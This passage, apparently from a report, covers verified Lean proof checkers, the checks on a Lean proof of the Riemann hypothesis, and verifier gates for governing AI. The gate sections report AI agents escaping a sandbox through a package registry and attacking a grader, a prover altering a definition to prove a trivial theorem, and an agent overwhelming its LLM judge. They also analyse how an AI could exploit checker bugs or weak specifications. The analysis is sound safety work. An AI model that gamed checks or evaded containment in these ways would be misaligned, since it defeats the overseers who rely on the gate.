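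MetaRocq also assumes that the guard checker is correct. Both Rocq bugs that public advisories credit to Stérin and Brossard were in the guard checker, so MetaRocq's proof would not have ruled them out.

Lean4lean is Carneiro's attempt to do the same for Lean. He wrote the checker in Lean so that he could also prove theorems about it in Lean. In January 2025, Broekhoff listed three remaining stages: a formal version of the type theory, a proof that the kernel is sound, and a formal proof that the theory is consistent. In December 2026, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the theory but that nobody had published the result.

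Until the proof covers the whole checker, the unproved parts can contain ordinary bugs, as the Collatz bug in lean4lean shows.

### How con-leche came about

Breitner spent part of a leave that began in July 2026 experimenting with Lean. Carneiro had not finished the theory for lean4lean, so Breitner looked for a shortcut. He tried to build a *verifying* checker, which justifies each step as it goes, instead of a *verified* one. This resembles an SMT solver that writes a certificate for every answer.

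On 30 July he described the plan to Claude. They would start from nanoda and add a small LCF-style proof system for set theory. Whenever the checker simplified one expression to another, it would prove that both stood for the same set. Whenever it worked out an expression's type, it would prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set.

After a few weeks, the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. This was partly because it built and passed around long statements about sets, and partly because of a difference between type theory and set theory. Suppose the checker is simplifying "the function that adds 1, applied to 3" to "3 + 1". In type theory, if the whole expression has a type, the rules guarantee that its first part is a function and that 3 is a suitable input. In set theory, the fact that the whole expression belongs to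 some set guarantees neither. The checker therefore had to examine the parts again before every such step, and Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax".

Breitner abandoned the checker but kept one part of it, which became lean-inductive-models. When Lean's official kernel translates a nested inductive type into simpler ones, it copies over the resulting recursor and its rules. Breitner needed proofs that the copied rules were correct, so his program generated them as ordinary Lean theorems. He announced the tool on 17 August in the Lean chat channel for AI-authored projects.

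The tool can now construct any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones: equality, quotients, natural numbers, a type with a single member, and pairs in which the second item's type can depend on the first item. Lists of numbers show how such a construction can work. A list becomes a pair that holds its length and its contents, so the list 7, 4 becomes

(2, (7, (4, ∗)))

where ∗ is the only member of the one-member type. The rules for computing with lists become theorems about these pairs. A checker that reads the translated proof needs to understand only the five basic types, and it can avoid the complicated code behind the Collatz bug. In Breitner's Lean Kernel Arena, an entry called ind-models, which appears to use this tool, gave the right answer on all 247 tests with an expected result. It took slightly longer than the official kernel on Mathlib.

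Lean's developers also revised the logic to make checkers easier to write, in a project called the Kernel Logic Renovation. By November, Breitner had created a checker called con-leche. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), there are formal proofs "relative to set theory" that neither con-leche nor a related checker, con-ron, can accept a false proof. These proofs would also answer the concern about Lean's logic, because they cover the logic as well as the code.

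| Checker | What the proof establishes | Proved in | How far down it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | Every exported theorem is valid | HOL4 | Machine code |
| MetaRocq | The checker accepts exactly the well-typed expressions, given a correct guard checker and computations that end | Rocq | Rocq source code |
| lean4lean | Unfinished | Lean | Lean source code |
| con-leche | The checker accepts no false proof, relative to set theory | Lean, apparently | Lean source code, apparently |
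| con-ron | The checker accepts no false proof, relative to set theory | The communities do not specify | The communities do not specify |

Con-leche is written in Lean, so it normally depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. A proof about its source code would not rule out a fault in them, such as the overflowing reference counter. Con-ron avoids that dependence because it is written in Rust. The communities claim no correctness proof for con-agua, which is written in assembly language.

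Though proved correct, con-leche checks Mathlib in 17 minutes of processor time, half as long as the official kernel takes. It can't check some valid proofs that use features it doesn't support, and it declined one large development in the Arena, `cedar`.

AI is well suited to writing a verified checker because users don't have to trust the author. They need to read the correctness theorem, but a proof checker can check the rest. The program that checks con-leche's correctness proof is an ordinary Lean kernel, which might have a bug. The Arena reduces this risk because one of its valid tests, called `con-leche`, appears to be an export of the checker's own code and proof. Of the 36 entries, 27 accept it, including con-leche, whose own result adds no assurance.

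### The proof that Alpöge released

The *zeta function* starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis states that every other zero is a complex number with real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and a proof in Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which adapts a method for a simpler version of the problem. He also drafted a prose version with Claude but did not publish it, because it was more than 250,000 pages long. Mint quotes his admission that he released the argument before mastering "a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

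The announcement came one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge rejects the cynical interpretation of the timing, and the results of the checks do not depend on his motives.

### The four criteria

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as criteria in a joint statement on 21 November, in which they expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

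Their first criterion is that the formal statement must be correct. Alpöge used Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* notes that this definition fits on one line. In words, if zeta of s is zero and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is necessary because zeta has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input.

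A one-line formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis can still be wrong if the definition of zeta it uses contains a mistake. Loeffler and Stoll, who describe Mathlib's version in a peer-reviewed paper, mention another formal statement by Gomes and Kontorovich but had not tried to prove the two equivalent. Such a proof would have been a useful cross-check.

Volunteers found a better cross-check after the release. By a classical theorem, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to *Robin's inequality*, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040,

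σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n)

Here σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors, and e^γ is a constant of about 1.781. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,878. For n = 5,040, they add up to 19,344, over the limit of about 19,237. Zeta doesn't appear in the inequality. According to Maier, the volunteers proved the inequality by combining Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalization, and comparator accepted the result. If Mathlib had defined zeta wrongly, this derivation would probably have failed.

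The second criterion is that the library compiles. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises publishing a Lean proof as a complete project, because the project files fix the exact versions of Lean and its libraries. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's library and obtained the same proof export. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who kept a public log of the checks, found no errors in the files. He and other volunteers also confirmed that the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones. A second build, in a sandbox with no network access, produced the same export byte for byte.

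The third criterion is that the code must prove the intended statement. The communities wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann hypothesis. They compared that statement with Alpöge's theorem using comparator and con-leche's own comparison function, and both showed an exact match.

The last criterion is that the proof itself is valid. Nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accepted the proof export. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and Xataka reports that it used 80 processor threads. Lean4lean reached a computation limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

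Sutherland's log also covers axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Four of these theorems extend the Riemann hypothesis to *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of zeta that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... In their statement, the communities vouch only for the Riemann hypothesis itself.

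### What was still running

The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But Maier, who followed Sutherland's log, writes that on the morning of 22 November neither the official kernel nor a variant called "paranoid" had accepted or rejected the full export. Comparator had also not finished the kernel stages of its run on the main proof. Buzzard had said that he was waiting for that run.

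The official kernel had accepted every module separately. The communities may have been referring to those checks, or to another run they knew of. The difference matters because a module-by-module check reads Lean's compiled files, which a hostile metaprogram can corrupt.

Comparator had finished its full run on the theorem about Robin's inequality, whose proof depends on Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If that run included everything the theorem relies on, an isolated kernel had already checked Alpöge's proof. On 23 November, Xataka reported that all the kernels had accepted the proof, but did not mention the unfinished runs.

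By the time of Maier's account, no check had rejected the proof. The difficulties were practical. For example, some checkers came with a newer version of Lean and could not read the older export. Sutherland put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on its website on 22 November, according to unwire.hk. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even a correct solution has to go through this process, so the listing doesn't mean that the institute doubts the proof.

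### What would have to be wrong

If the Riemann hypothesis is false, something in these checks must have failed. The ranking below orders the possible failures by plausibility, based on judgement rather than calculation.

The most likely failure is a fault that affects all the checkers. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean would each have to accept an invalid step, and none of the Lean kernel bugs published in the summer of 2026 is known to have affected all three. Con-leche and con-ron would also have to accept it, despite their correctness proofs. That could happen if the correctness theorems misdescribed Lean's rules or if the running programs behaved differently from the code in the proofs. Con-leche was new, and few people had had time to study its theorem. The two verified checkers may also share a design, in which case a mistake in that design could affect both.

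The invalid step would also have to be in Alpöge's 17 million lines, either by accident or because Claude had learned to exploit such a fault. Maier notes that some of the code skips the checks Lean normally makes before the kernel, which leaves the kernels as the only safeguard. This combination is very improbable, but it ranks first because the alternatives are even harder to believe.

An error in Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis comes second. For most AI-written proofs it would come first, since every checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. It ranks lower here because the statement is short, experts examined it, and it existed before the proof. The error would also have to leave the derivation of Robin's inequality valid.

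A fault in the exporter is even less likely. The same exporter processed both the reference statement and the proof, so it could distort both in a way the comparison would miss. But the official kernel and lean4lean also accepted the compiled modules, so the exporter's fault would have to coincide with a bug in both of those checkers.

The least likely explanation is an inconsistency in Lean's logic, which is the only way a valid Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be wrong. If the hypothesis were false, Robin's inequality would fail for some particular n, and a long enough calculation in Lean could prove that it fails. Lean would then have proved both the inequality and an exception to it. If Carneiro's argument holds for the current logic, ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals would also be inconsistent, which would be a bigger discovery than a proof of the Riemann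 hypothesis. A hardware error is about as implausible, because many people ran the checks on different machines.

More kernels would do little about the first possibility unless their developers understood Lean's rules differently. Having logicians study the correctness theorems of con-leche and con-ron would help more. Mathematicians could also find a version of the proof that is short enough to read and does not depend on Lean. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft that explains its methods.

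## When the verifier is the gate that governs an AI

If the checks on Alpöge's proof were wrong, mathematicians would have time to find out before the error did much harm. Some researchers want to use verifiers to decide what an AI may do, where mistakes would do more harm.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this proposal its name. The AI may produce a plan, a program or a control signal, but nothing takes effect until a verifier approves it. That takes three components:

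- A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the AI's output.
- A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes that the output meets the specification in the world model, or puts a proven limit on the chance that it doesn't.

Take an AI that writes the control program for a pump that fills a water tank 200 centimetres deep. The specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, the pump raises the level by at most 10 centimetres a minute and nothing else raises it. The AI submits a program that reads the level once a minute and pumps only if it is at or below 180. As its proof, the AI supplies an invariant, as programmers do for loops. Here it is "the level is at most 190":

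1. The tank starts at 100.
2. If the level is at or below 180, a minute of pumping brings it to 190 at most. If it is above 180, the pump stays off and the level doesn't rise.
3. A tank filled to 190 has not overflowed.

This proof covers every minute the pump will ever run, and the verifier has only three short steps to check. Nobody has to understand how the AI came up with the program.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing and fuzzing reach level 5 at most, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify what it has not yet covered. They argue that people don't need to understand a long proof, because a few hundred lines of code are enough to check it. HOL Light's kernel is about that size, but Lean's is many times larger, so the argument is weaker for a gate built on Lean.

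### Why passing tests is not enough

Kang and Kim explain why a gate needs proofs. A single example is enough to establish that a program has an exploit, which logicians call a Σ₁ statement. The claim that a program has no exploit is a Π₁ statement, meaning that it covers every possible input, so testing a million inputs without finding an exploit rules out only those inputs.

They also apply their theorem about proposers and verifiers to security. Under mild assumptions, any automatic procedure that gives up after trying a limited number of candidate exploits on a program will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however clever the AI that suggests the candidates. This result rules out a single procedure that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, as the tank example shows.

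A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can be in. Kang and Kim accept this but point out that n bits of memory allow up to 2ⁿ states. Just 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A sandbox doesn't avoid the problem either, because it contains a program only if it blocks every way out. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped from in July 2026. The agents got out through the package registry, which supplied software to the sandbox and had limited internet access.

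Kang and Kim define assurance as something a system either has or lacks, which makes testing look less useful than it is. If a pump program handles 3,000 randomly chosen days without failing, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one such day in a thousand. This bound is useful for ordinary weather but means little if an AI can choose the conditions.

### Where the proposal stands in 2026

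The largest effort to build such gates has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. It set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AIs. In August 2024, t3n's *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren* described gatekeepers as purely hypothetical, because formal verification worked only on fairly small systems.

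ARIA has since changed course. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building verification tools. International agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. A gatekeeper can only constrain models that are run behind it, and the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available.

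ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of work on physical systems and is funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In its 2026 funding call, ARIA asks for software components whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Verifying such components is a much narrower task than gating everything an AI does, but it has a better record. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

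### What changes when acceptance triggers an action

A mathematician who learns of a kernel bug can recheck old proofs with the patched version. The operator of a gate can do the same, but by then the gate may have allowed something that can't be undone. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that approves DNA sequences for synthesis only if the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. If the verifier wrongly accepts a proof that a pathogen's sequence meets that limit, rechecking the proof will reveal the mistake, but the DNA may already have been made.

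Experts may also not have time to check the proof. Three days passed between the release of the Collatz "disproof" and the diagnosis of the bug, and volunteers spent more than a day checking Alpöge's proof. The owner of a water tank can wait that long for a new pump program, but a system that balances a power grid can't wait a day before each action. Where possible, it is therefore safer to approve a controller once, in advance, than to approve each of its actions.

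The AI also chooses what to submit. If the verifier returns error messages and allows more attempts, the AI can use them to search for soundness bugs. Operators can limit and log the attempts, but honest attempts at a proof often fail at first too, so strict limits could block legitimate work, and failures alone don't show that the AI is looking for a bug.

Wrong rejections can also cause harm when the verifier governs an AI. A proof of a theorem can wait if one of five checkers wrongly rejects it, but a self-driving car still has to do something when the gate rejects its next manoeuvre. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. Each checker added to the gate makes a false accept less likely but hands control to the backup more often.

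### When the AI and the gate share a failure mode

The chance that an unsafe plan gets through is

P(the AI submits an unsafe plan) × P(the gate passes it, given that this AI submitted it)

Developers can estimate the last factor by writing unsafe plans themselves and counting how many pass the gate. The estimate will be too low if the AI and the gate have a *shared failure mode*, meaning any link between them that makes the AI's unsafe plans more likely to pass than the developers'.

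**The AI writes the specification.** Suppose the AI also wrote the world model for the tank and forgot to include rain. Its pump program will ignore rain, and the gate will pass the program because the world model has no rain in it. Meituan's prover did something similar when it changed 2025 to 15 in a definition and then proved the resulting trivial theorem.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' plan for training AI verifiers, one model translates mathematics into formal statements and another tries to prove them. A translation counts as correct if the prover succeeds and the statement is as useful for proving other results as the original. The usefulness test would probably catch an empty statement, but a slightly weakened one could pass, and training would then reward the translator for making statements easier to prove.

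People can counter this by writing the specification themselves, or at least settling it before the AI starts on the proof, and by testing it on systems they know to be faulty. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes an example from 2026, in which DeepMind's AI agents verified parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. On older versions with known flaws, the agents found the flaws and could not complete the verification. A specification too weak to exclude those flaws would have let the old versions pass. The project took four weeks to cover parts of one protocol. People reviewed the work at key stages, and it built on earlier verification by the Signal Foundation. Testing a specification on old flaws also shows only whether it excludes mistakes that people already know about.

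A gate exists to check proofs that an AI writes, and the Collatz file, which passed two kernels, shows how it can fail. The defence is to export the proof and run several up-to-date checkers on it. Wrong rejections are a bigger drawback here than the added computing time.

**The AI writes the checker.** There seems to be no public case of an AI weakening a checker for its own benefit. But the same model can already help with both proofs and checkers. Breitner worked with Claude on an earlier checker before he created con-leche, which later accepted a proof Alpöge had found with Claude. If Claude misunderstood one of Lean's rules, the mistake could in principle affect both a proof and a checker. Operators can guard against this by keeping at least one checker written by people and paying someone who understands it to maintain it.

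If the AI writes the checker's correctness proof, a soundness bug in the kernel that checks this proof could let the AI get a faulty checker certified as correct. Patching the kernel would then not be enough, because the faulty checker would stay in use and keep producing false accepts. Nobody has reported such a case. Operators would have to recheck the correctness proof after every kernel fix, which takes little computing time, and have logicians read the theorem, though qualified logicians are scarce.

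**The AI has read the checker's bug reports.** Kumar cannot rule out that his model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Private reporting helps if operators install the fix before the details are published. An operator who relied on CVE entries would have run a vulnerable gate for more than three weeks after the Collatz fix. A cautious operator would suspend the gate as soon as a report appeared and accept the downtime.

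An AI that controls the computer on which the checker runs doesn't need a soundness bug. Hanson's bogus proof of Fermat's theorem worked by corrupting a number in memory. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI's agents attacked the grader in July before they attacked anything else. Yet Ammann wants the checker close to the model, possibly "co-located with the LLM", so that agents can propose and check proofs quickly.

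That is reasonable while an agent is still searching for a proof. For the final approval, a separate computer should receive only the exported proof. This requires a second machine and adds a short delay. Even then, an attack on the hardware may succeed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips.

**The same model reviews the result.** A model that accepted a bad step when writing a proof will probably accept it again when reviewing it. The evidence on AI reviewers in general is mixed. Claude correctly identified the Collatz proof as a cheat, but the agent in the Gaia2 experiments learned to overwhelm the language model that judged it. Nobody seems to have measured whether models miss their own exploits more often than those of other models. Until somebody does, the safer choice is a reviewer from another developer,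 tested regularly on planted false proofs. This requires computing time for a second model and produces some false alarms, such as when o3 and Claude Opus 4 rejected a valid proof because they couldn't follow it.

### The specification gap

Suppose a storm adds 15 centimetres of water to the tank while the pump is off and the level is at 190. The tank overflows, even though the proof was valid, the checker worked, and every other checker would have accepted the proof. This failure illustrates the *specification gap*, the difference between what the proof establishes about the model and what people wanted from the real system.

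An error can lie in the specification as well as the world model. If a tank supplies a hospital, defining safety as "never overflows" is a misformalization, because a program that never pumps satisfies it while letting the tank run dry.

Kang and Kim list four conditions that a proof of safety depends on and cannot itself establish:

- The verifier accepts only valid proofs.
- The theory behind it is consistent.
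- The formal definition of a violation matches what people mean by one.
- The *schema*, which ties each symbol in the model to something in the deployed system, fits that system.

The condition that the verifier accepts no invalid proof is itself a Π₁ statement, so no finite set of tests can establish it. A kernel that rejects every invalid proof in the Lean Kernel Arena may still accept an invalid proof that isn't in the Arena.

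Mathematicians don't need the schema, because a theorem about the zeta function, for example, has no deployed system to match. They do need the definitions, and the review status listed in OpenAI's October catalogue of formal proofs was "unchecked". The schema was at fault in the July escape. The tests treated the package registry as a channel for fetching software, but the agents could also make the real registry send requests of its own. Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the tested model would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

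Developers can narrow the gap by building worse conditions into the model. If it allows up to 5 centimetres of rain a minute for as long as the rain lasts, no program that controls only the pump is provably safe, because the water level can rise while the pump is off. The failed proof is useful because it shows the owner that a drain is needed, but a drain costs money, and if the model allows for everything that might go wrong, no program can be proved safe.

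Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If the level rises with the pump off, the model is wrong and the backup should take over. They suggest approvals expire after a set time, so that the AI has to get a new one. Monitoring works for a tank that fills slowly, but it wouldn't help with a DNA sequence that turned out to be dangerous only after delivery.

### Objections to formal guarantees

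Critics often argue that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing a person to act in many different ways instead of predicting one. They add that a dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too.

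This last reply is weak because, like a tester facing an attacker, the gate needs a model that is right about every plan the AI might submit, while the AI needs one that is good enough for a single plan to succeed. They are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing those assumptions down where a regulator can dispute them.

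Writing the specification is just as hard. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a definition of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues accept is a vague concept. Easier substitutes tend to stop working once a capable AI optimizes for them. The researchers answer that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. Both points are fair, but a system can be certified against a faulty specification, and people who trust the certificate may stop watching for the failures it misses.

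Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees take highly specialised labour even for relatively simple software, and they expect AI to do most of it. The Signal project suggests that this has begun, though on a small scale. The work still needs considerable funding. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the 2026 funding call, lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified components, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks them.

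Ammann writes that the approach should not require blind trust in AI, but concedes that how much AI can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. This is a problem for a method meant to control untrustworthy AI, and the thesis does not resolve it.

### Soundness bugs or the specification gap?

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that helps to compare the two risks. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A plan with a valid proof then stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If there is also a chance δ that the gate accepted an invalid proof, the guarantee falls to (1 − ε)ⁿ − δ. With invented values of one in 10,000 for ε and one in 1,000 for δ, this gives:

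| Steps | Guarantee if the proof is valid | Guarantee with possible soundness bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 36.7% |

A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours, so errors in the model add up quickly. This is a good argument for approvals that expire. The soundness bug hardly changes the result.

The error rates for real systems are unknown, but specifications seem to go wrong far more often than kernels. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found hundreds of defects in benchmark problems, which are much easier to formalize than harm. By comparison, Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs in the summer of 2026. These counts measure different things, but a new specification is more likely to contain a mistake than an honest proof is to trigger a kernel bug.

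However, the table treats ε and δ as fixed, and an AI that looks for weaknesses can raise both. A soundness bug can also do more damage than a specification gap. Leaving rain out of the model lets the tank overflow in a storm, but the AI still can't get approval to run the pump nonstop, because that is unsafe even in the model. If the AI has a proof of False that the gate accepts, it can get any plan approved by attaching the proof, so δ is 1 for those plans until someone patches the checker. A patch protects everyone who installs it, whereas people have to look for specification gaps separately in each new system.

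For an AI that gives advice or runs a business, the specification gap is clearly the larger risk, and perfect checkers would barely reduce the total. Checker bugs make up a larger share of the risk for narrow properties, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, because people can write the specification carefully once and use it for years. ARIA's move from gatekeepers to verified components makes the specifications easier to get right, so soundness bugs matter more to the programme than they did under its original plan.
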